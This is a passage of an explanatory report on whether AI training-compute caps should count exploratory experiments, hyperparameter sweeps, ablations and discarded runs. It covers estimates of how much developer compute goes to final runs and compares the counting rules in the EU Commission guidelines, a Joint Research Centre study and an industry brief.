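# Whether exploratory experiments, failed runs and hyperparameter sweeps count against a compute cap

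## What does a training-compute cap limit, and what work surrounds a training run?

A training-compute cap limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps for the largest general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and coding agents, to keep anyone from building a system too dangerous to control. Training one of these models occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so the operations can be counted, at least in principle. But developers first train many smaller models to find out how to build the large one, and they discard nearly all of them. By most estimates, this surrounding work takes more computation than training the released models. Whether a cap covers it depends on how the rule defines "training".

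### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a computer. This measure is a total, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second.

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs the model forward to get a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. It then works backward from the error to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. The sum is six operations per parameter per token, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*,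 a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommend the resulting formula for most purposes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Under the formula, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, close in size to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A small experiment with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes 6 × (10⁹) × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The large run uses as much compute as 300,000 such experiments.

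The formula is rough because it ignores some computation that grows with the length of the texts. The error is small for Llama 3.1 405B, where Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those go into the formula.

One can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak operations that a workload performs, typically 20% to 60% when training language models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the small experiment would take about eleven days on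 a single A100, which a university group can afford. The large run, which only a few companies can afford, would take roughly nine weeks on 16,384 of the newer H100 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Pre-training, post-training and the reason for counting compute

Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model acquires general knowledge by learning to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers track progress by the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The second phase, post-training, combines fine-tuning on worked examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models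 to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. For accounting purposes, a final training run is the pre-training and post-training that directly produced a released model.

Post-training used to take so little compute that it could be ignored. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14%. A year later Erben and colleagues reported that post-training had taken about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which they said they would not have foreseen a year before. A definition of training that covers only pre-training can therefore now leave out a significant share of a model's compute.

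*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the practical reason for counting operations when the worry is about what a model can do: developers and governments often learn of a model's capabilities only after training, or even after release. The compute figure is available earlier, because developers plan before booking thousands of chips, and the company that owns the data centre can check it. Compute also tracks capability to some extent. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which loss falls smoothly as training compute rises. Particular skills improve less smoothly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability then appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10²² FLOP.

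The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model each year with the same number of FLOP. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credited much of the recent progress to algorithms.

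### Caps and reporting thresholds

A reporting threshold is an amount of training compute above which developers take on certain duties but may keep training. Nearly all existing law on training compute works this way. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise, and the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a similar threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it.

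Under a cap, the developer must stop at the limit. Caps exist mostly as proposals, many of them for international treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing such agreements, four of which set numerical limits. It separates "strict" limits, above which the activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. The strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 36 times the lowest limit, while under the highest a developer could use 27 times as much compute as that model needs on a single run and still comply.

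*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the lowest limit. Its draft treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips could perform in about a week. The 1-billion-parameter experiment uses about one-eightieth of that amount, but about 8,300 such experiments would together use as much compute as the treaty allows for one training run.

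Compute is an imprecise proxy for risk, and that imprecision does more harm in a cap than in a reporting threshold. A threshold that catches a harmless model gives its developer some extra paperwork, but a cap prevents the model from being trained. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve as a first filter, with evaluations of the model itself deciding most of what follows. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international "Pause Button" for large training runs, counters that evaluations can miss unanticipated failure modes and would use them only to adjust the compute limit over time. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training limits work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and if models trainable below the limit remain non-dangerous.

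### From the first experiment to the released model

Developers start by training small models to answer questions they can't settle by reasoning alone, such as how many layers the final model should have or how much of its training text should be computer code.

A *scaling experiment* is a set of small training runs that a developer uses to predict how a much larger run will perform. The developer might train the same design at 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, plot loss against compute, and extend the curve to the size it wants to build. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of the model's size. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, a hundred times as much as the 1-billion-parameter run, so the largest run uses almost all of the set's compute.

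The developer also has to choose hyperparameters, the settings of the training process. Two examples are the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the parameters, and the batch size, the amount of text in each step. A *hyperparameter sweep* is a set of many runs that differ only in these settings, done to find the best values. Trying five learning rates with each of four batch sizes takes twenty runs, or 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP at the 1-billion-parameter scale. An *ablation* is a run with one component changed or removed, to learn what that component contributes. If the loss goes up when the developer leaves out a filter on the training data, the filter was helping. The categories overlap, since a developer may well repeat a sweep at several model sizes and fit a scaling curve to the results.

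Meanwhile, other teams prepare the data, some of which now comes from existing models. In *synthetic data generation*, a model produces text, worked solutions or computer code for training another model. This requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. A 400-billion-parameter model that produces a trillion tokens uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP, around 2% of the large run, without updating any parameters.

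Before committing the full cluster, a developer may do a *rehearsal run*, a short stretch of training at or near full scale, to check that the software runs reliably, the loss falls as predicted and chip utilisation is acceptable. The developer usually discards the resulting model, although the chips have done the same kind of computation as in the real run.

Pre-training then begins, on so many chips that failures are frequent. While Meta trained Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, according to Erben and colleagues. Developers therefore save the state of the model at intervals. A *restart* means resuming a run from an earlier saved state after a crash or a training fault, such as a sudden jump in the loss. The cluster must repeat the work it did between the last save and the failure. A hardware count includes those repeated steps, but the six-operations formula, applied to the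 planned number of tokens, leaves them out.

Post-training follows, usually in several rounds. Reinforcement learning makes it hard to separate training a model from running it, because the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. Producing the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues.

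An *abandoned run* is a large run that the developer stops early, for example because the loss has stalled or a better design has turned up. An *unreleased model* has finished training, but the developer keeps it in-house, perhaps to generate training data for its successors. The broader term *discarded run* covers any training run whose weights, the parameter values it ends with, go into no released model. Sweeps and ablations are nearly always discarded runs, and so is a failed attempt at a flagship model, even if it used 100,000 times as much compute as any of them. A side branch is not a discarded run if the developer later averages its weights into the released model, which Erben and colleagues describe as standard practice at some companies.

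Published figures rarely cover this whole sequence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that estimates of a model's "training compute" typically include only the final pre-training run, not earlier test runs or later fine-tuning. The EU AI Act uses a wider measure, cumulative training compute, which includes computation for activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. It can also be unclear what a single figure covers. For example, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish's Twitter account that Anthropic's figure of under 10²⁶ FLOP includes post-training.

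The accounting question is which of these operations should count against a cap. A per-run cap applies to each training run or model separately, while a per-developer cap applies to the total compute a developer uses, usually over a fixed period such as a year. That total could be as broad as research compute, which is all the compute a developer uses for research and development, including final training runs but not serving customers.

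## How much of a developer's compute goes to final training runs?

Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute between final training runs and other work. Some of the best outside estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry and has pieced together spending and model sizes for OpenAI and two Chinese companies. Epoch estimates that the final runs of released models took less than a quarter of each company's spending on research compute. A few open developers, who publish their models' weights and much of how they built them, have counted their own chip-hours. Final runs took from under a fifth to almost two thirds of those hours, depending on the developer.

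### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch started from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, as reported by *The Information* and *The New York Times*. According to those reports, OpenAI's compute costs for the year were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for customers, and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion would be one year's share of a larger bill. Epoch assumed the bill was spread over two years, which makes it $2 billion, and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D). It combined the two items because outsiders do not know how OpenAI distinguishes "training" from "research". OpenAI rented almost all its chips in 2024, so these bills cover nearly all the compute it used.

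Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs. It included the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, Epoch had better evidence about the hardware than about the number of operations. Some of the hardware evidence came from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, multiplying the high figures gives $1.2 billion, and multiplying the geometric means of the ranges gives about $390 million.

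For the other models, Epoch assumed ranges of training compute, from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP for the video generator Sora Turbo. For the o-series reasoning models, it assumed 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the models that OpenAI presumably built them on. All the final runs came to about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that.

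Epoch warns that the investor documents are not completely reliable, partly because they contain projections for the last quarter of 2024. The amortisation assumption matters fairly little. Final runs would make up 12% of R&D compute if the $1 billion were the whole research bill, and 7% if it were a quarter of the bill. Uncertainty about GPT-4.5 matters more, but even at the top of all three ranges, that run would have taken only 24% of the $5 billion. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If estimates for OpenAI's runs are also too high, the true share is below 9.6%.

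### Two Chinese companies' filings

MiniMax and Z.ai, which is also known as Zhipu AI, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their R&D compute spending in the process. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the filings to extend Epoch's estimate. They knew the spending this time, so the uncertain part was the cost of the final runs. For most models they calculated it from Epoch's figures for training compute:

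cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Training the 400-billion-parameter model requires 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections, can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At 25% utilisation, the run needs about 40 million chip-hours, which cost $81 million at $2 each. Denain and Wu considered utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour plausible for this kind of training, so the run could cost between $43 million and $202 million. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, but gave the range as 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix.

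They drew 50,000 random combinations of values to estimate the uncertainty. In each draw, they gave every model the same price and utilisation, reasoning that market conditions affect all models together. This keeps errors on individual models from cancelling out and making the total look more certain than it is.

A company pays for training months before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu again started the release window a quarter after the spending window. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with its 2025 releases, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute, 22.6% of it on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing services, not its own hardware, so the true share for final runs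 may be lower.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's median estimate for training it is $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. The top of that interval exceeds the $32 million that all of MiniMax's final runs would have cost at a 22.6% share. They defend the median by pointing out that Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, and that companies tend to spend more on training their commercially important models. If they leave the Hailuo family out of the final runs, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. This is a lower bound, because the spending total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

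Denain and Wu also used the figures to test whether followers need fewer experiments than frontier companies, and so put a larger share of their compute into final runs. A company at the frontier has to run experiments to find out what works, while a follower can pick up the results from papers, rumours or the leader's own models. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's if Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) draws a narrower conclusion, which the same numbers support better, that even with copying, MiniMax and Z.ai still spent much more on experiments than on final runs.

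### From dollars to operations

By these estimates, counting only final runs would miss 77% to 90% of research spending at the three companies. But a training-compute cap limits operations, and a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail, and researchers stop to debug, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy. Denain and Wu mention this problem but don't try to correct for it.

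The correction is short if all the work pays the same price per chip-hour. Let *s* be the final runs' share of spending, and let *r* be the utilisation of all other R&D work divided by the utilisation of the final runs. Then:

final runs' share of operations = *s* ÷ (*s* + *r* × (1 − *s*))

For OpenAI, *s* is 0.096. If everything else ran at half the utilisation of the final runs, *r* is 0.5, and the final runs' share of operations is 0.096 ÷ (0.096 + 0.5 × 0.904) = 17.5%. The last column of the table gives the value of *r* at which final runs would make up half of all operations.

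| Developer | Final runs' share of spending | Share of operations if other work ran at half the utilisation | Relative utilisation at which final runs reach half of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 17.5% | 11% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22% | 14% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 37% | 29% |

The factor of one half is an illustration, but only an extreme gap in utilisation would overturn the result for OpenAI. If its final runs achieved 40% utilisation, its other research would have to average about 4% for the two to use the same number of operations. The result for MiniMax is less robust, since an average of 12% would be enough. If other research ran at half the utilisation of final runs, counting only final runs would miss 63% of MiniMax's research operations and over 80% of OpenAI's.

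Those percentages cover more than experiments. Denain and Wu's remainder includes scaling experiments and tests of new ideas, but also synthetic data generation, basic research and training runs for models that were never released. It also includes any runs for models that a company supplied directly to customers without a public release, though Denain and Wu doubt this changes much. A rule-maker might want to treat these activities differently, because training an unreleased flagship model is nearly the same as a final run, while generating synthetic data updates no parameters. The companies' spending totals do not separate these activities, so the 90% for OpenAI is an upper limit on the share that sweeps, ablations and scaling experiments could have used.

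### What open developers counted

Open developers report on much smaller projects, but in more detail. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) itemises the compute used to pre-train SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. The main run used 384 chips for 30 days, or 276,480 chip-hours. Ablations for pre-training took another 69,120, and ablations for mid-training, a phase in which the model trains on more carefully chosen data, took 46,080. Debugging and a fault that forced the team to restart the main run used a further 46,080. The main run therefore accounted for 63% of the total.

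Hugging Face's team ran over 100 ablations. To test architecture choices, they mostly trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, each such run takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a six-hundredth of the main run's compute.

The share is high for at least two reasons. The total covers only pre-training, so it leaves out all the trial and error of post-training. The team also began with a proven design, adapting the architecture of Meta's Llama models and its own recipe for the earlier SmolLM2. Hugging Face warns that ablations take substantial compute for developers who want state-of-the-art results, change the architecture or lack a proven recipe. Frontier companies presumably fit all three descriptions at times.

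The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has published two accounts of its OLMo models. In the first, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured electricity use for models of up to 13 billion parameters. They counted 813 development runs, which took 680,000 chip-hours and 459 megawatt-hours. The runs they classed as final used 913 megawatt-hours, two thirds of the combined energy. But six of the models from those runs were internal experiments that Ai2 never released. Without them, the final runs of released models took 60%.

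Most of that development was done on models the same size as Ai2's main releases. Of the 813 runs, 531 involved models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and these used about 70% of the development energy. The runs were far shorter than the final ones.

The second account covers Olmo 3, Ai2's family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, released in both instruction-following and reasoning versions. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million chip-hours in total, of which 1.49 million, or 17.8%, went to final runs. They also give the split for each stage. In the table, preference optimisation means training on pairs of better and worse answers.

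| Stage of Olmo 3 | All chip-hours | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 31.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 300,000 | 21,000 | 7.1% |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 1,900 | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 8.2% |
| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 17.8% |

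Each later stage takes little compute to run once, but Ai2 ran it many times. In mid-training, the team spent 39 hours trying out data mixtures and recipes for every hour of final training. Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth in development work to the number of cycles of trial and error. A project limited to pre-training has one big cycle, while Olmo 3 had at least six. The growth was also steeper than they state. They recall development as about half of total compute in the 2025 paper, but that paper's figures show that development used half as much energy as the final runs, or a third of the total. In the Olmo 3 project, development used 81% of chip energy.

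This table omits the compute Ai2 used to generate synthetic training data, which was 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a government supercomputer with a different type of chip. Morrison and colleagues list those hours separately because the chips are not comparable. Their emissions estimates can be compared because they use the same carbon intensity throughout. They estimate 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide for data generation and 647 tonnes for the final runs, so generating the data used slightly more electricity than training the finished models. Including data generation in the total lowers the final runs' share to about 16%.

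It could also be hard to tell a sweep from a final run. For one stage of the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 trained two versions at different learning rates and merged their weights. Morrison and colleagues count both as final runs. If Ai2 had kept only the better version, the other would have been a discarded run from a very small sweep.

Chip-hours avoid differences in price but do not account for utilisation. Lower utilisation during development would narrow the gap between development and final runs when measured in operations, as the formula above shows, although Morrison and colleagues write that it would widen the gap. Their power measurements give a rough indication of the size of this effect. Development took 82.2% of the chip-hours and 80.9% of the chip energy, so a chip on development work drew about 92% as much power as a chip on a final run. The same comparison in the 2025 paper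 gives a figure closer to 70%, but Ai2 had trained one of those final models on another cluster, which makes that figure less reliable.

A chip can draw a lot of power while performing few operations, so power is only a rough guide to compute. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that generated the model's attempts drew about 600 watts each, nearly as much as in pre-training, but generating text typically achieves lower utilisation than training on it. The chips that updated the model spent about three quarters of the time waiting for those attempts. The gap in utilisation between pre-training and reinforcement learning was therefore probably wider than the gap in power, but there is no evidence here that it was wide enough for final runs to account for most of Olmo 3's compute.

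Morrison and colleagues note that their development share falls within the 77% to 90% that Denain and Wu found at companies. The match is encouraging because Morrison and colleagues used measurements, while Denain and Wu relied on accounts. The comparison is limited, though, because the company figures include basic research and data generation, while the Olmo figure covers the development of a single model family. Ai2 also works at a much smaller scale. The largest Olmo 3 run took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-operations formula, a thirtieth of the 400-billion-parameter model's compute.

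### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known figure for the cost of a model covers only its final training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, stated in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total is $5.576 million.

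DeepSeek added that the $5.6 million covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It gave no figure for that excluded work, which is most of what this section counts. If V3's final run had the same share of spending as the final runs at Epoch's three companies, full development would have cost between $25 million and $58 million at the same rental price. This is only an analogy, since DeepSeek may have spent a larger or smaller share on experiments than they did. But comparing $5.6 million with another company's annual research budget means comparing one run with work on many models.

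The statement also shows how a developer could report compute accurately under a narrow definition and leave a regulator with little idea of its research effort. Pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-operations formula, but no one can calculate the compute used in experiments from that figure.

### Newer figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

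Denain and Wu hoped that IPOs by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would bring better data, and Anthropic has since filed for one. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. R&D compute must therefore have cost at least $4.5 billion in six months, close to Epoch's estimate for OpenAI in all of 2024. These figures separate R&D from serving customers, but they don't show how much of the R&D spending went to final runs.

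That budget is also growing quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics from inside the company, and expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate to slow down.

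For OpenAI, the final runs' share may have fallen since 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's smaller final run to new post-training methods, which let OpenAI get better results from a smaller model. Those methods needed a lot of testing. Press-reported projections showed OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

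Later figures fit that projection. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split about evenly between R&D and serving customers, and that its commitment to spend around $50 billion in 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget. These figures imply that OpenAI spent a little over $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled during that year. A regulator who looked only at final training runs would have seen compute fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, even though spending on the research behind them rose by well over half.

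## What do current laws and accounting guidelines count?

Legislators have so far used training compute for reporting thresholds, not caps, but they still had to decide which operations count. Anyone drafting a cap would probably start from their definitions and from the guidelines that regulators, companies and researchers have written for similar thresholds. Nearly all of these texts leave out experiments, either explicitly or by not mentioning them. The main exception is a 2025 proposal by three researchers to count all the compute a developer uses in producing a finished system.

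### The European Commission's guidelines

The most detailed official rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU AI Act. The Act's preamble explains cumulative training compute in one sentence, giving pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission decided against a complete list because methods vary widely and change quickly. As a general rule, it asks providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

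This broad count applies to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. The Commission also treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For models without systemic risk, it counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. Compute used to generate training data therefore counts towards the higher threshold but not the lower one.

The annex then gives examples of compute that providers need not count, including recomputing intermediate results to save memory and testing the model, such as with evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The exclusion that matters most for experiments covers compute that enhances capabilities "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's two examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results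 the developer discards.

Most of the work around a final run fits this description. A sweep of twenty small models gives the developer a learning rate for the next run, an ablation shows that a data filter helps, and a scaling experiment produces a curve. The developer discards the weights, and a researcher applies the result to later models. The Commission accepts that such work makes models more capable, so the exclusion depends on how the benefit reaches the model. It also rests on the assumption that a human learns from the experiments, which becomes doubtful when AI systems run them.

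Experimental models are also unlikely to cross a threshold on their own, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, unlike the compute used for discarded runs. If a developer generates 100 samples with a model and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the whole batch to obtain the 10. If a 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens, the full 8 × 10²³ FLOP counts even if the developer keeps only a tenth of the text. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

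Necessity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the developer also needed the sweep's nineteen losing runs to identify the best learning rate, and those runs do not count. The ten samples count because they become training material for the model, whereas the winning run supplies only a setting. Work therefore counts if its product enters the model, as data or as weights, but not if it affects the model only through what people learn from it.

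Some cases are hard to classify because the guidelines contain no rule for deciding where one experiment ends and the next begins. Suppose a developer tries five ways of generating maths problems, uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP on each, and trains the final model only on the output of the best one. The developer counts 2 × 10²³ FLOP if these are five separate experiments, four of which failed, but 10²⁴ FLOP if they are one batch from which it selected one fifth of the output.

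Choosing among whole models raises a similar problem. A developer might train five full-size versions with different settings and release the best. Researchers learn which settings work from the other four, which suggests leaving those runs out. But picking the best of five finished models also resembles picking the best 10 of 100 samples. The annex doesn't settle whether the four runs count, and the amounts are large. Four extra runs of the 400-billion-parameter model would add 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

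The rule for weights is clearer. A developer that merges or averages several models, or starts training from existing weights, must include the compute used to train all of them. Ai2 merged two versions of Olmo 3 that it had trained at different learning rates, so the compute for both would have counted under this rule.

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. Providers need not count the compute that trained the teacher, but they must count the compute the teacher uses to generate non-public training data. The Commission also exempts the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

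The Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to fine providers. It accepts estimates of training compute within a 30% margin of error. The guidelines do not bind providers, though, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines, but there is no good evidence that it did so in 2026. In May 2026, its web page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake, since the day and month match the original.

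### The Joint Research Centre study's test

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed a test that requires less judgement about what makes a model capable. The developer asks two questions about any computation:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

If either answer is yes, the computation counts.

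Because of the second question, the count includes work such as generating the model's attempts for reinforcement learning. The Go positions that AlphaGo Zero reached by playing itself were useful mainly to AlphaGo Zero at that stage of its training, so the compute it used to choose moves counts. A collection of synthetic maths problems could train any model, so Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute that produced it. They compare such data to text written by people. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in the count, and the Commission's guidelines follow the preamble.

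A single procedure can include both compute that counts and compute that doesn't. Erben and colleagues discuss preference optimisation for Ai2's Tülu 405B. Producing the prompts, answers and ratings does not count, because other models could reuse them. The procedure must also calculate how probable each answer is according to a reference copy of the model, and this does count because those probabilities are useless for training a different model. This calculation and the training it supports together take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly an eighty-thousandth of the model's total.

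For a hyperparameter sweep, the answer to both questions is no, so none of the sweep's 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP counts. The twenty small models have their own parameters, and the developer trains them before the final model exists, so nothing in the sweep can depend on the final model's state.

An ablation on a separate small model is treated the same way. The case is less certain if the developer copies the real model partway through training, continues each copy on a different mixture of data, and picks the mixture that helps most, because that choice depends on the model's current state. Erben and colleagues would count active learning, in which a procedure selects training data according to the model's current performance. A researcher who compares the copies and picks a mixture is doing something similar by hand, but the copies are discarded branches, which Erben and colleagues would not count.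 This uncertainty could affect much of a developer's compute, since Ai2 used far more compute to try out mid-training mixtures for Olmo 3 than for the final mid-training.

An abandoned run does not count if the developer discards its weights, even if the run reached 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 12,000 times as much compute as the sweep.

If the developer reuses the weights, the total depends on how it combines them and which counting rule applies. Erben and colleagues would add up the training compute of models merged by averaging their weights. For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, they would by default count only the largest, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's rule on combined weights appears to give 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues chose their default for practicality and accept that a developer could use it to hide compute.

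They call their approach "inclusion by default", but the default covers only computation that contributes directly to parameter updates. They recommend ignoring discarded branches and counting only the final training run. They argue that such experiments are best seen as advancing the field in general, much as earlier work provides insights that benefit a new model. This argument suits research on a new training algorithm, which a company might use for years and eventually publish, but it suits a sweep much less well. A sweep finds good settings for a particular design, often for one planned model, and the field learns nothing from it if the company keeps the result to itself.

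Under the study's proposal, developers would also not have to track minor operations in detail if together they use less than 20% of total training compute, although a regulator could still ask about any particular technique. Erben and colleagues chose 20% because estimates from two standard methods differ by nearly that much even after averaging, and they saw little point in tracking amounts smaller than the measurement error. The allowance covers work that would otherwise count, such as a small round of fine-tuning. The 20% limit does not apply to experiments, which do not count however large they are.

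Leaving up to 20% of operations untracked matters little for a reporting threshold, because the thresholds are set a factor of ten apart. Under a cap, a developer could use this allowance as extra capacity. After filling a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with tracked operations, it could perform another 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP before the untracked part reached 20% of the total.

### The industry rule and the case for counting everything

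In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading AI companies, recommends excluding discarded versions and branches because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". The word "explicitly" matters because the losing runs of a sweep do supply information, by leading the developer to choose a different learning rate, even though no one copies their weights into the released model.

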